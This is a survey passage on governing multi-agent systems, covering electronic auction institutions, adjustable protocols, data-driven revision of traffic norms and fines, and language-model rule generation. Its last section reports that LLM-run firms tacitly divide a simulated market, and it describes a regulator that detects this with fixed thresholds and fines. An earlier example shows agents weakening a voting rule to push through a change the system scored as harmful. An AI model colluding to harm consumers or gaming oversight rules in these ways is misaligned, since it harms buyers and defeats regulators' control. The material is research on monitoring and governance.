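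Their method replaces the norm with the closest one that the camera can check and that prohibits only what the original prohibits. On this road, the new norm bans going faster than 70. Drivers who obey the original limit are never penalized, but drivers going 70 aren't either. The substitution also makes the real standard explicit, which matters to agents that decide whether to comply based on what the enforcer can detect. Finding the best substitute can take exponential time, and they show that the problem itself is that hard under a standard assumption in cryptography.

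They also considered what happens if the model is incomplete. A substitute norm that fits one transition system may do so only by coincidence. For example, if every route to the start of a speed-limit zone happens to cross a certain bridge, the designer could use "the car has crossed the bridge" in place of "the car has entered the zone". A new road that avoids the bridge would make this substitute fail. They therefore require a substitute to work in every transition system that satisfies a set of background facts, so that it still works when new moves are added. The background facts still have to be true. One of these facts in the speeding example is that the car has at most one speed, and if the camera mixes up the readings of two cars side by side, the driver who gets the fine may have been obeying the limit.

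## Electronic auction houses: unknown agents, fixed moves

In Blanes, a fishing port in Catalonia, an auction house sells each day's catch. Staff label every box with the weight, variety and quality of the fish. The auctioneer starts at a high price and calls lower ones until a buyer says "mine". The buyer pays the auction house, which keeps a commission and pays the fishermen. Buyers need enough credit to bid, so the auction house can treat "mine" as a commitment to pay.

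*Regulating Virtual Interactions* (Noriega 2007) uses this market as its main example of an electronic institution, a software environment where agents can affect one another only by sending messages that an explicit protocol allows. Noriega's research institute near Barcelona first built Fishmarket, a computer version of the Blanes auction, and then MASFIT, which lets remote buyers' software agents bid in several ports at once against people in the halls. *Fencing the Open Fields* (Noriega 2006) described MASFIT as a working system in user tests, awaiting commercial deployment. By 2007, Noriega was calling it a production system.

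The guards in the previous section depended on a complete model of what agents could do. The designer of an electronic institution has such a model even for strangers' agents, because the designer decides in advance what counts as an action.

### Roles, messages and scenes

Every agent in the institution takes on a role. *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) separates internal roles, such as auctioneer, from external ones, such as buyer. Only the institution's own staff agents can take internal roles. Rights and duties belong to the role, so every buyer agent has the same ones regardless of who built it.

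Agents act only by sending messages. Noriega writes a message as

$$\lambda(speaker, hearer; \varphi; t)$$

where $\lambda$ is the type of speech act, such as a request or a promise, $\varphi$ is the content and $t$ is the time. The content can use only the institution's own vocabulary. If that vocabulary has no term for something, no agent can mention it.

Each message belongs to a scene, which is a conversation with a fixed protocol. A simplified bidding scene has three states.

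| State | What can happen | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| no box on offer | the auctioneer offers a box at a starting price | box on offer |
| box on offer | a buyer sends "mine" | box claimed |
| box on offer | time runs out and the auctioneer calls a lower price | box on offer |
| box on offer | the price falls to the reserve without a bid | no box on offer |
| box claimed | the auctioneer declares the sale | no box on offer |

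While a box is on offer, a buyer can send "mine" or stay silent, and nothing else has any meaning.

Transitions connect the scenes and control which roles can move between them, and when. In the Blanes version, buyers go from an admission scene to the auction room, and from there to a settlement scene or the exit.

Some messages also create obligations in a later scene. For the fish market, such a rule could be

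$$uttered(auction,\ sold(box, buyer, price)) \rightarrow uttered(settlement,\ pay(buyer, price))$$

Once the auctioneer has declared a box sold, the buyer has to pay that price in the settlement scene.

### One buyer, from entry to payment

Suppose a restaurant wants to buy hake through a software agent. The owner first signs a contract with the auction house and sets up a line of credit. The agent then asks to enter, and a staff agent in the admission scene checks that it is allowed to buy. MASFIT has two such checks, one for the whole federation of markets and one for each auction house, because every house wants to decide for itself whom it admits.

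The agent can enter the auction room once the auctioneer is ready and there are goods to sell. A box of hake opens at €12 a kilo, and the price drops four times a second. The owner has set a limit of €9, so the agent sends "mine" when the price reaches it. The auctioneer declares the sale, which obliges the agent to pay. The agent moves to the settlement scene, pays and leaves. A designer can make payment a condition of exit, so the protocol could have stopped the agent from leaving without paying.

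The auction house never needed to know why the agent chose €9.

### How AMELI enforces the protocol

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes the platform that runs these institutions. The platform is designed for agents that different people write in different languages, and that may be selfish or even fraudulent. It reads the protocol from a file, so the same software can run a fish market or a different kind of institution. Researchers have since revived the approach for language-model agents.

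When an agent enters, AMELI gives it a governor, a software component that belongs to the institution. The agent can communicate only with its governor. When the restaurant's agent sends "mine", the governor forwards the message to a scene manager, which tracks the scene's current state. The scene manager checks whether the message matches a move available from that state and satisfies any conditions on that move. If so, it updates the state and sends the message to the recipients' governors, which deliver it. If not, it doesn't pass the message on, and the sender's governor reports the failure.

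Esteva and colleagues show one such refusal in another market, where buyers and sellers both name prices. A buyer called BIGWire tried to submit a demand for 0 units at €18. The scene manager rejected it because it broke a condition in the specification, and would have done so whether BIGWire had a bug or was testing the market for weaknesses.

This is regimentation, because an agent can attempt a forbidden message but the attempt changes nothing in the institution. Unknown agents can still join and leave, keep their internals hidden, and follow any strategy that uses the institution's fixed set of moves. Noriega describes MASFIT as combining "generous openness of access and highly inflexible interaction conventions".

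Payment is an obligation, and regimentation is ill-suited to enforcing obligations. MASFIT handles this with the line of credit. If a buyer defaults, the auction house draws on the credit to pay the seller itself, so payment no longer depends on the buyer acting.

### Guarantees that survive strangers

The strongest argument for this design is that every possible history of the institution is a path through the protocol, so the designer can prove things about the institution before any agents join. Arcos and colleagues describe ISLANDER, a design tool that checks that agents can always get from any scene to the exit and can reach the scenes where they have to fulfil their obligations. Those results do not depend on the agents' code, so they cover agents that are incompetent, hostile or not yet written. In *Engineering Multi-agent Systems as Electronic Institutions*, Sierra, Rodríguez-Aguilar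 and colleagues (2004) add simulations with different populations of agents before the institution opens, because these checks cover only the structure of the protocol.

The design also avoids the problem of the robot whose brakes failed. Actions in the auction are messages, so an attempt and its result are the same event. For example, saying "mine" counts as a bid as soon as the scene manager records it as one.

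Buyers also benefit, since they can keep their strategies secret. *Normative Systems* (De Vos, 2025) recommends institutions for this sort of reason, as "a non-invasive way to constrain software components in open architectures". The fish market is also a convenient testing ground because it works regardless of what is inside an agent. *Trading Agents in Auction-based Tournaments* (Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2000) used it as the basis for contests between human and software traders of any complexity.

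AMELI thus shows that regimentation can work in open systems, provided that somebody controls the only channel through which agents can act. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues) illustrates where that control ends. A bank can make it impossible to overdraw an account, because the account is a record on its own computers, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account contains. A marketplace likewise cannot force a seller to ship goods. The fish market suits regimentation unusually well because the auction house has the fish in its building and a claim on the buyer's credit.

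Buyers still have to trust whoever runs the governors. In MASFIT, the company that supplies the enforcement technology also offers ready-made buyer agents, which Noriega says blurs the distinction between the independent market-maker and the buyer. Arcos and colleagues also do not claim full openness. Their method is for independent agents willing to conform to a common, explicit set of conventions.

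### Spoiled fish and private deals

Suppose a box of hake gets warm after staff have labelled it. The label has not changed, so in the protocol the box is identical to a fresh one. With every component of AMELI working correctly, the restaurant's agent bids, the scene manager accepts the bid, and the agent owes the money.

A buyer in the hall could have looked at the fish. The auction systems send remote agents the registration of goods and the details of each round, which can include the label but not the smell, although Arcos and colleagues say that these agents get the same information as buyers who are physically present. The fresh box and the spoiled box are therefore indistinguishable to the agent, in the sense used in the first section. Unless the designer provided a message for complaints, the agent cannot report the problem either, so its owner has to telephone.

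The institution cannot detect agreements made elsewhere either. Three restaurants could agree beforehand to stay silent until hake falls to €5, and both their messages and their silence would comply with the protocol. Noriega says that an institution in principle disregards agreements and misconduct outside it. The institution has to rely on contracts and law for some things that the auction needs, such as fishermen bringing their catch to the auction house instead of selling it directly to buyers.

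The protocol can also block moves that nobody objects to. If the owner types the wrong limit and the agent buys at €19, AMELI lets the agent cancel its message only until the system has processed it. After that, the agent cannot withdraw the bid unless the protocol includes withdrawals, even if the seller and the next buyer would agree. The governor cannot make an exception because it follows only the specification.

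An unwanted box of fish is a small loss, but the same rigidity could be dangerous in a hospital, as Noriega himself points out. Medical protocols seem suited to an electronic institution because they are repetitive and involve clear roles, but physicians need room for "unforeseen developments, atypical cases and unprecedented situations". He leaves open whether such an institution would be feasible, safe or lawful there.

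Fishmarket's designers met an unforeseen state when they moved the auction from the hall to a computer. Two software buyers with the same strategy can bid at the same moment, and if the auction repeats the round, they tie again, possibly forever. The designers had to add a tie-breaking rule. Such a repair is technically easy, since AMELI only has to load a new specification, but a person has to notice the problem and write the rule because the agents cannot do so from inside the system.

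Compranet, the Mexican federal government's online procurement system, leaves more to human judgement. Suppliers can ask for clarifications, the parties can adjust schedules, and an appeal can force the process to start again. Noriega attributes the looser enforcement to Compranet's legal basis, which fixes only basic procedures and leaves participants some leeway. Speed probably matters too, since people have time to consider an odd case during a purchase that takes one to three months, but not during an auction that calls four prices a second.

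### Letting agents change the protocol

Artikis argues against relying only on regimentation. A rigid system may put agents off joining, and violations can still occur if the enforcement device is faulty. His alternative lets agents change the protocol while it is running.

In his example, agents called subjects share a resource, such as a processor, and a chair decides who gets it next. Three of the rules are adjustable:

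- The chair can choose the next subject by order of request, at random, by giving priority to a particular kind of use, or by giving priority to subjects without sanctions.
- The chair may give the same subject the resource at most 3, 6 or 9 times in a row.
- The subject that has the resource may use it for anything, or only for the use it stated in its request.

This makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions of the protocol. Artikis excludes the three versions that give priority to a particular use but then allow any use, because a subject could name the favoured use to get priority and then do something else.

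Excluding a version means that no agent has the *power* to propose it, so a proposal to adopt it has no effect. If an agent has the power to make a proposal but not the *permission*, the proposal still counts, but the agent incurs a sanction. Rule changes can therefore involve both regimentation and sanctioning.

Permission depends on two tests. The first is how far the proposed version is from the current one. The designer gives each value of each rule a number and chooses a measure of distance. Artikis uses a weighted sum of differences in his experiments:

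$$d(p, p') = \sum_i w_i\,|q_i - q'_i|$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the two versions, $q_i$ and $q'_i$ are the numbers for their $i$-th rule, and $w_i$ is that rule's weight. For example, if the limits of 3, 6 and 9 are numbered 0, 1 and 2 and every weight is 1, raising the limit from 3 to 9 is a change of distance 2. With a maximum distance of 1, agents would have to go through 6 first. This is meant to favour gradual change, although what counts as gradual depends on how the designer numbered the options.

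The second test concerns expected utility, which could be based on how long agents wait for the resource. The new version must either reach a minimum utility or improve on the current version. Agents can also be obliged to propose a change when the current version falls below the minimum.

A proposal takes effect without a vote if another subject seconds it and nobody objects. An objection leads to a debate and then a vote, and agents can change the required majority by voting at a higher level. Artikis's example run has six subjects and a chair. The chair starts by assigning the processor in order of request, and changing this rule takes a 75% majority. Subjects 1, 2, 3 and 5 request the processor, in that order. Subjects 3 and 5 would prefer a random draw, which could get them the processor sooner.

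Subject 3 first proposes replacing the 75% requirement with a simple majority. The proposal passes both tests, and the subjects approve it by five votes to one. Subject 5 then proposes the random draw. It has the power but not the permission to do so, because the change fails the utility test. Subject 5 incurs a sanction and loses its vote, but the proposal goes ahead and wins by three votes to two. The chair then assigns the processor to subject 3, although subjects 1 and 2 asked first.

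Three votes out of five is 60%, and subject 5's vote would have raised the result only to 67%. Neither would have been enough under the original rule. Two agents therefore got a change that the system's own test had marked as harmful, only because they had first weakened the rule. One of them was sanctioned, but the change stayed in place. Artikis presents the run as a demonstration that software can work out each agent's powers and permissions as events unfold, but it also shows how self-interested agents can exploit adjustable rules. A designer could prevent this by making the utility test a condition of power, but that would also block any good proposal that the test wrongly scores as bad.

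The agents also choose from a fixed list of rules. Artikis points out that if all versions of the rules are known beforehand, software can check each one before the system starts, so agents do not have to wait for lengthy proofs while it runs. But a vote can replace a misjudged rule only if a better one is already on the list. Buyers in a fish market could vote to change how the auctioneer breaks ties if the designer had provided several methods, but they could not vote to add a term for spoiled fish to the protocol.

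### Agents that adapt to norms they meet

Someone building an agent for an electronic institution can study the institution's protocol first. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) considers agents, such as robots that help people in daily life, that enter settings whose norms their builders did not know. It proposes a mechanism that lets an agent adjust its behaviour to norms it has just adopted.

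At each step, the mechanism looks for an action that the agent's existing decision procedure could choose and that also complies with the norms. If there is none, the agent can take any other compliant action it is capable of, or wait if the norms allow it. If it can do neither, it stops. An agent with no norms behaves as it did before, at least as long as its original procedure gives it something to do.

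Stopping is not always acceptable. In one example, a care robot must leave a patient's room as soon as the family comes in, and must hold a device as soon as a physician asks. If the family arrives just as the physician makes a request, the robot cannot do both, so it stops. It is then *weakly* compliant, because every step before it stopped satisfied the norms. But the family and the physician would both say it had broken their norm. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore define *strong* compliance, under which every step of every possible run must satisfy the norms, and stopping to escape a violation counts as a failure.

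They prove that an agent is strongly compliant exactly when it never reaches a state of conflict. A conflict arises when the norms require an action the agent cannot perform, two actions at once, or an action that they also forbid. Some sets of norms can never cause a conflict. If all the norms prohibit actions in the next step, any agent can comply, because it can always wait. Obligations cause no conflict if no two apply at once and the agent can always perform the required action. The norms in the care-robot example fail this test, so the people in charge could discover the conflict before the robot enters the room.

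"Never stop in the corridor" is one of the riskier norms. The formal language cannot directly prohibit waiting, so the designer would have to write an obligation to move, which causes a conflict as soon as the robot cannot move. If the robot can move but a person is lying in front of it, there is no formal conflict, and the mechanism makes the robot drive on.

AMELI's governor is outside the agent and works with any unknown agent. The mechanism that van Riemsdijk and colleagues propose is part of the agent, so whoever runs the corridor or the hospital has to trust that the builder installed it. They also assume that the agent has already decided to comply, and that the norms refer to facts and actions it can represent.

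## Simulated motorway traffic: revising norms from data

Artikis's protocol let agents vote only for rules that the designer had listed beforehand. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) instead have software write new rules from records of what agents did and whether the system met its goals. They assume that the designer of an open system cannot predict how agents built by strangers will react to a norm, so no norm written in advance is sure to work in every situation. The goals may also change later.

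Norms and goals also often concern different things. A road authority wants no collisions, but it cannot achieve this by prohibiting them, because they also depend on other drivers and the weather. It has to prohibit something the driver controls, such as high speed, and find out from data whether this helps.

### Prohibitions with a deadline

The test case is a 10 km stretch of motorway, and every norm on it is a conditional prohibition with a deadline, written as in the first section but without the sanction:

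$$(\varphi_C,\ \varphi_P,\ \varphi_D)$$

Here $\varphi_C$ is the condition, $\varphi_P$ is what the norm forbids and $\varphi_D$ is the deadline. For example, $(km_2 \wedge car,\ sp_{70},\ km_7)$ forbids cars from going faster than 70 km/h from the second kilometre until they reach the seventh. The safety-distance norm $(km_2 \wedge car,\ dist_{10},\ km_7)$ has the same form, where $dist_{10}$ means that the vehicle is less than 10 metres behind the one in front.

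The monitor records each vehicle's trip as a trace, a sequence of ten states, one per kilometre. Each state contains the vehicle's position, its type (car or truck), its top speed in that kilometre and its smallest distance from the vehicle ahead. A trace violates the norm if $\varphi_C$ holds in some state, $\varphi_P$ holds in that state or a later one, and $\varphi_D$ does not hold in either of those states or any state between them. A car that reaches 80 km/h in the fifth kilometre violates the speed norm above, but a car that reaches it only in the eighth does not.

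### Treating a norm as a classifier

An evaluator, which can be a person or a program, labels each trace as good or bad depending on whether the trip helped to meet the system's goals. The revision software receives only the labels and does not know what the goals are. It treats the norm as a classifier that sorts trips into compliant and violating ones. A perfect norm would make every bad trip a violation and no good trip one. The norm's accuracy measures how close it comes:

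$$acc = \frac{\text{good trips that comply} + \text{bad trips that violate}}{\text{all trips}}$$

The software can revise a norm in three ways. *Weakening* makes the norm forbid less, by narrowing the condition, narrowing what it prohibits, or letting it lapse in more states. *Strengthening* does the reverse. *Altering* can mix these changes in any way, so the new norm may forbid some things the old one allowed and allow others the old one forbade.

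*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) shows that finding a norm that classifies every trace correctly is NP-complete. Data-Driven Norm Revision (DDNR), proposed by Dell'Anna and colleagues, therefore looks for a better norm rather than a perfect one, and runs in polynomial time.

DDNR first generates candidates from facts in the recorded trips. To weaken a norm, for instance, it can take a trip that violated the norm and add a fact from the state in which the norm came into force to the norm's condition. To strengthen a norm, it can find a compliant trip in which the vehicle did what the norm prohibits while the norm was not in force, and extend the condition to cover that moment. DDNR then calculates each candidate's accuracy and keeps the most accurate one, or the original norm if no candidate beats it.

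### Six trips

A small invented data set shows how this works. Each vehicle drives at a steady speed, and the original norm limits cars to 90 km/h between the second and seventh kilometres. A trip is good if the vehicle keeps its emissions low and covers the 10 km in under 450 seconds, which requires an average speed above 80 km/h.

| Trip | Goals | Original: cars, 90 km/h | Weakened: cars, 110 km/h | Strengthened: all vehicles, 90 km/h | Altered: all vehicles, 110 km/h |
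|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car at 85 | met | complies | complies | complies | complies |
| car at 100 | met | violates (wrong) | complies | violates (wrong) | complies |
| car at 140 | missed | violates | violates | violates | violates |
| truck at 95 | met | complies | complies | violates (wrong) | complies |
| truck at 120 | missed | complies (wrong) | complies (wrong) | violates | violates |
| truck at 60 | missed | complies (wrong) | complies (wrong) | complies (wrong) | complies (wrong) |
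| **Accuracy** | | 3/6 = 50% | 4/6 = 67% | 3/6 = 50% | 5/6 = 83% |

Raising the limit to 110 km/h stops the norm from penalising the car at 100 km/h. Extending the old limit to trucks correctly penalises the truck at 120 km/h but also penalises the harmless truck at 95 km/h, so accuracy does not change. Making both changes raises accuracy to 83%.

The slow truck remains a problem because it arrives late, and no speed norm of this form can prohibit its trip without also prohibiting the good trip of the truck driving at 95 km/h. The vocabulary has facts such as "faster than 50 km/h" but no facts such as "slower than 50 km/h", and DDNR's formulas have no "not". Everything the monitor can record about the slow truck's speed is therefore also true of the faster truck, so 83% is the best possible result on these six trips.

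### Results on simulated traffic

Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 simulations in SUMO, an off-the-shelf traffic simulator. Each simulation enforced one randomly chosen speed norm on 1,500 vehicles, a random mix of cars and trucks. Three-quarters of the vehicles always obeyed the norm, while the rest ignored it and drove as fast as they could. A trip counted as good if it took less than 450 seconds and its CO₂ emissions always stayed below 100 grams per second.

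| Norm | Average accuracy, best candidate | Average accuracy, random candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | |
| Weakened | 56% | 52% |
| Strengthened | 75% | 51% |
| Altered | 78% | 51% |

On average, 52.5% of the trips were good, so a norm that prohibited nothing would have been 52.5% accurate. The original norms were barely more accurate, mostly because they were too lax. Picking a candidate at random brought no improvement, so the gains came from testing the candidates against the data.

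The gains also varied widely, from none in at least a quarter of the simulations to 88 percentage points in one, with a median of 10. A gain of 88 points is possible only if the original norm misclassified nearly every trip. Good trips that broke the norm never exceeded 16% of a simulation's traffic, so most vehicles in that simulation must have obeyed the original norm and still missed the goals, and the revised norm prohibits what most of them did.

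Such a norm can be accurate and still make traffic worse. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a speed limit so strict that every vehicle crawls and a jam forms. Every trip is then bad but obeys the norm, so DDNR can only make the norm stricter, although the designer should probably raise the limit. They recommend collecting data under different norms, or with no norm, and leave repeated revision of a running system to future work. In their experiments, they score the revised norms on recorded trips and do not measure how traffic changes once drivers must follow them. They had already warned in *Reasoning about Norms Revision* that the effect of enforcing an altered norm is hard to predict.

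The revised norms were less accurate on new traffic. When the researchers held back a quarter of each simulation's trips for testing, the revised norms were 78% accurate on these trips, the same as on the rest. On new traffic recorded with no norm in force, they were only 59% accurate, compared with 50% for the original norms, so the average gain fell from 24 points to 9. This second test is closer to an open system, where new agents may behave differently from those in the data.

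They also tested DDNR on a speed norm and a distance norm together. Revising each norm separately improved both, but reduced the average number of good trips that complied with both from 690 to 641 out of 1,500. Choosing the two revisions jointly raised that number to 695, but it also let 355 bad trips comply with both, compared with 207 under separate revision. Which method is better depends on whether it is worse to penalise a harmless driver or to miss a harmful one.

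### Changing the fine instead

A designer can also keep the norm and change the penalty. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) tests this on a simulated two-lane ring road. The operator wants short lap times and few halted cars, and fines drivers who break a speed limit or drive too close to the car in front. An earlier version of the method, published in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna et al., 2019), could handle only one norm at a time.

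To choose new fines, the software needs to know whether obeying each norm helps. It learns this with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. The network links the context (how many cars there are and whether an obstacle blocks part of the road) to whether drivers obey each norm, and links both to whether the system meets its goals. Obeying a norm $N$ helps in context $c$ if

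$$P(O_{true} \mid N_{ob}, c) > P(O_{true} \mid N_{viol}, c)$$

$O_{true}$ means that the system meets its goals, $N_{ob}$ means that drivers obey the norm, and $N_{viol}$ means that they violate it. The software tries to reduce violations if the inequality holds and to allow more of them, usually by lowering the fine, if the reverse holds. Some norms do harm when everyone obeys them, so the highest fine is not always the best.

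The software also needs an estimate of how much drivers will pay to break a norm. In one of the simulated populations, a quarter of the drivers will pay up to 2 units, a quarter will pay up to 1, and the rest will pay nothing. A fine of 1 therefore leaves at most 50% of drivers with a reason to break the norm, a fine of 2 leaves at most 25%, and a fine of 3 leaves none.

Suppose the fine for speeding is 1, 30% of drivers speed, and the network shows that obeying the limit helps. The software raises the fine to 2, because at most 25% of drivers would speed at that level. It then records what drivers do under the new fine, updates the network, and repeats the process until the system meets its goals often enough.

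Dell'Anna and colleagues compared six strategies for deciding which violations to reduce or increase. Each of two norms had four possible fines in each of two contexts, which gave $(4 \times 4)^2 = 256$ combinations of fines. They ran 12 experiments with different driver populations and norms, and the number of combinations that met the target ranged from 3 to 96 across experiments. The most reliable strategy calculates how much the violations of all norms need to change together. In every experiment, it had to try no more than 5% of the combinations on average.

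The paper compares this with a random search that would try 98.8% of the combinations in the hardest experiment. But 98.8% is simply the share of combinations that fail there, which a random search would try only if it were as unlucky as possible. If three of the 256 combinations work, a random search that never repeats itself needs an average of

$$\frac{256+1}{3+1} \approx 64$$

tries, or 25% of the combinations. The best strategy is therefore about five times as fast as chance in the hardest experiment, which is still a substantial improvement. In the easiest one, chance would need fewer than three tries, so there was little to gain. The average also hides some slow searches. From the worst starting point in the hardest experiment, the best strategy needed 162 revisions, and drivers on a real road would have to live with each unsuccessful combination while the software collected data on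 it.

This method suits an open system less well than DDNR, which treats agents as black boxes. The method assumes that its estimate of drivers' preferences is accurate and that neither the population nor its preferences change. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that agents could declare their preferences before joining, or that the system could learn them from behaviour. But a stranger's agent might have reason to misstate its preferences, and agents that come and go may leave too little data to learn from.

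A fine also cannot make agents follow a norm when circumstances prevent them. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a rule that vehicles must always exceed 70 km/h. In dense traffic, even drivers unwilling to pay any fine have to slow down. Circumstances can likewise prevent agents from following the rule "never stop in the corridor".

### What revision can and cannot repair

Both methods can repair a norm that produces the wrong result in a situation the vocabulary can describe. If a speed limit for all vehicles is too low for trucks, DDNR can narrow the limit's condition so that it applies only to cars. If a fine deters drivers from a violation that would help traffic flow, the 2020 method can lower the fine. Carmakers make a similar revision when they recall vehicles already on the road to change their software.

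Neither method can add a fact that the monitor does not record. In the motorway simulation, CO₂ emissions depend partly on acceleration, which is not in the vocabulary. A driver who accelerates hard and one who accelerates gently can therefore produce the same trace, and no norm in this vocabulary can distinguish between the two trips even if one is labelled bad and the other good.

Identical traces with different labels suggest that a fact is missing, but DDNR follows the majority label. Dell'Anna and colleagues imagine ten trucks with the same trace, of which nine have good trips and one is in a traffic jam. Prohibiting that behaviour would classify one trip correctly and nine incorrectly, so DDNR tends to leave it legal. This is sensible for a traffic jam, but not if the tenth truck killed somebody. DDNR can use a measure that gives serious errors more weight, but the norm would then penalise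 nine harmless trips to prevent one harmful trip, because it still could not distinguish them.

One of the six strategies in the 2020 paper includes a more explicit warning for cases in which agents mostly obey the norms, and obeying them works better than violating them, but the system still misses its goals. Dell'Anna and colleagues conclude that in such cases there is "probably some aspect of the system that has not been considered". The software can detect this pattern but can't identify the missing aspect, so a person has to investigate.

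Somebody also has to label the outcomes. Travel time is easy to measure for each trip, but a traffic jam is a property of the whole road, and it may be unclear which trips contributed to it. If the goal is to satisfy users, feedback may arrive only every few weeks.

Learning from outcomes also requires harm to occur first. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that data might show that collisions always happen at high speed, which would justify a speed limit, but those data would exist only after the collisions. This delay may be acceptable for emissions or late arrivals, where each bad trip does little harm and there are many to learn from. It is much harder to accept for a rare accident, and a danger that has never occurred does not appear in the data.

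### New words from language models

Some work on writing norms automatically goes beyond a fixed list of simple facts. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews methods that use variables, which let one norm cover many objects but do not give the monitor a new kind of fact. It also reviews a framework in which agents can request new norms. Requests could help with gaps that only the agents notice, such as the spoiled fish that remote buyers could not report.

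Language models can propose rules in ordinary English, with a far larger vocabulary, but it is hard to make sure that somebody can check those rules. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant that keeps check-in records and wants a rule about staff attendance. A language model may write a convincing policy that relies on a tracking system the restaurant doesn't have, or on statements from staff that nobody records.

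Before writing a rule in English, their method therefore builds it from five parts: whom it covers, what triggers it, what it requires, what counts as evidence, and how to enforce it. The candidates for each part come from templates, the restaurant's list of roles and places, its records, and a language model. A filter discards most proposals that the records do not support. The software then tries 200 changes to the combination, such as swapping one kind of evidence for another. It always accepts a change that raises the score. To avoid getting stuck on a mediocre rule, it also accepts a change that lowers the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/0.08}$. On 88 test goals, the average quality score, as judged by another language model, rose from 68.8% to 81.0%.

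This makes rules easier to enforce but limits them to what the system already records. If the warehouse in the corridor example has no record of people on the floor, the filter would presumably discard an exception for a person ahead, even though the norm needs that exception. A designer could still learn from the discarded proposals, because each one refers to a fact that the system might need to start recording.

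Cameras might supply some of these facts without a separate sensor for each. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* points out that models can use visual cues as well as text to judge whether somebody has violated a norm. Such a model could recognise a person on the floor even if no engineer had defined *personAhead*. If the operator had kept the video, the model could add the new fact to old traces, and DDNR could use it in a revised norm. This would shorten the repair, but the camera would still have to be pointing at the right place, and the model would have to recognise what the camera recorded.

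A language model can also change the rules while other agents are interacting. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), a separate model acts as rule designer. It can add plain-English rules to the other models' prompts, change how many rounds of messages they exchange, or change which of them can communicate. The paper describes this design as fairly basic and leaves changes to the agents' rewards for later work. The rule designer also reads information from every agent's context, the text the agent works from. Sharing that information is practical when one team runs all the agents, but companies that send their own agents into a shared market may refuse to reveal it.

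## Language-model firms in a simulated market: published rules and fines

Agents' trades are public even when their contexts are private. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a software regulator that relies only on the public record of these actions. It monitors two firms run by language models and fines them, under rules published in advance, when they appear to be dividing a market between them. The researchers compared this regulator with a written prohibition in the firms' prompts and with no regulation.

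### A market that language models tend to divide

The market comes from Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. Two firms sell the same two goods. In every round, each firm decides how much of each good to produce, up to 100 units in all. The price of a good falls as the total quantity $Q$ on sale rises:

$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

The firms compete by choosing how much to produce, which economists call Cournot competition. Each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. Each firm is a language model prompted to maximise long-run profit. The firms see recent market data and write notes to themselves, but cannot send each other messages.

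If a firm has unit cost $c$ and its rival makes $r$ units of a good, the firm earns the most by making $100 - c - r/2$ units. For either good, the low-cost firm therefore makes $x = 60 - y/2$ units and the high-cost firm makes $y = 50 - x/2$. Both equations hold only when $x$ is about 46.7 and $y$ is about 26.7, which gives a price of 63.3. Neither firm can then gain by changing only its own output, so economists use this outcome as the benchmark for firms that do not coordinate.

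Lin and colleagues found that language models often moved away from this benchmark. Each firm concentrated on the good it could produce more cheaply and left the other to its rival, a practice called market division that US authorities treat as illegal. In one run, two GPT-4.1 firms each ended up as the only seller in one market. Consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to 73% of its competitive level. Firms that had left a market did not return, although returning would have been profitable in the short run.

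### The governance graph

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' regulator uses a governance graph, a published file that lists every standing a firm can have and every permitted move between standings.

| Standing | Consequence | Way back to Active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | none | |
| Warning | a public notice | the warning expires |
| Fined | loss of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of 200 | a clean record, or a credit |
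| Credited | a short period of rehabilitation | the period ends |
| Suspended | no production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | the suspension expires |

A firm that keeps offending moves from Active to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended. A firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds without an offense and can use it to lower its fine by one level.

Two programs operate the graph. The Oracle turns market data into cases. It is ordinary code with fixed thresholds, not a language model, and it checks for four patterns:

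- the firms change their output sharply in the same direction in one round
- the firms' outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominates a good
- a firm concentrates on one good

The Controller then changes the firm's standing, but it can make only the moves listed in the file. It also checks that the firm's current standing allows the move and that any waiting period is over. It records each decision in an append-only log, with a cryptographic fingerprint of the rules in force, so an auditor can reconstruct why a firm paid a fine.

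The published specification limits what the regulator can do, whereas in the electronic fish auction it limited the agents. Because firms can choose any quantities within their capacity, the system relies on sanctioning and uses regimentation, in the form of suspension, only as a last resort.

Every round, each firm's prompt includes a notice with its standing, its penalties, its rival's standing and advice on how to recover. In one run, the notice to a GPT-5 Mini firm showed that the firm was losing 100% of its profits, that it had paid $3,028 so far, and that its rival was in good standing.

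### When a fine is large enough

The regulator does not need the firms to care about the rules, only about their profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

$$pS \geq \Delta\pi$$

where $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit per round from colluding, $p$ is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, and $S$ is the expected loss if it does, including fines and time under suspension. Better monitoring raises $p$, and heavier fines raise $S$.

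The two firms together earn the most when each makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other. Each then earns 1,800 a round, compared with about 1,444 under competition, so $\Delta\pi$ is about 356. A fine at the lowest rate would take 630. If that were the whole penalty, the regulator would have to catch the firms at least 56% of the time to cancel this gain. At the highest rate, which takes the full 1,800, 20% would be enough.

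The condition is too weak because it compares one round's gain with a penalty that may arrive several rounds later. In the experiment, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, by which time a firm could have collected several rounds of extra profit. The first step on the ladder is also just a warning, which costs the firm nothing.

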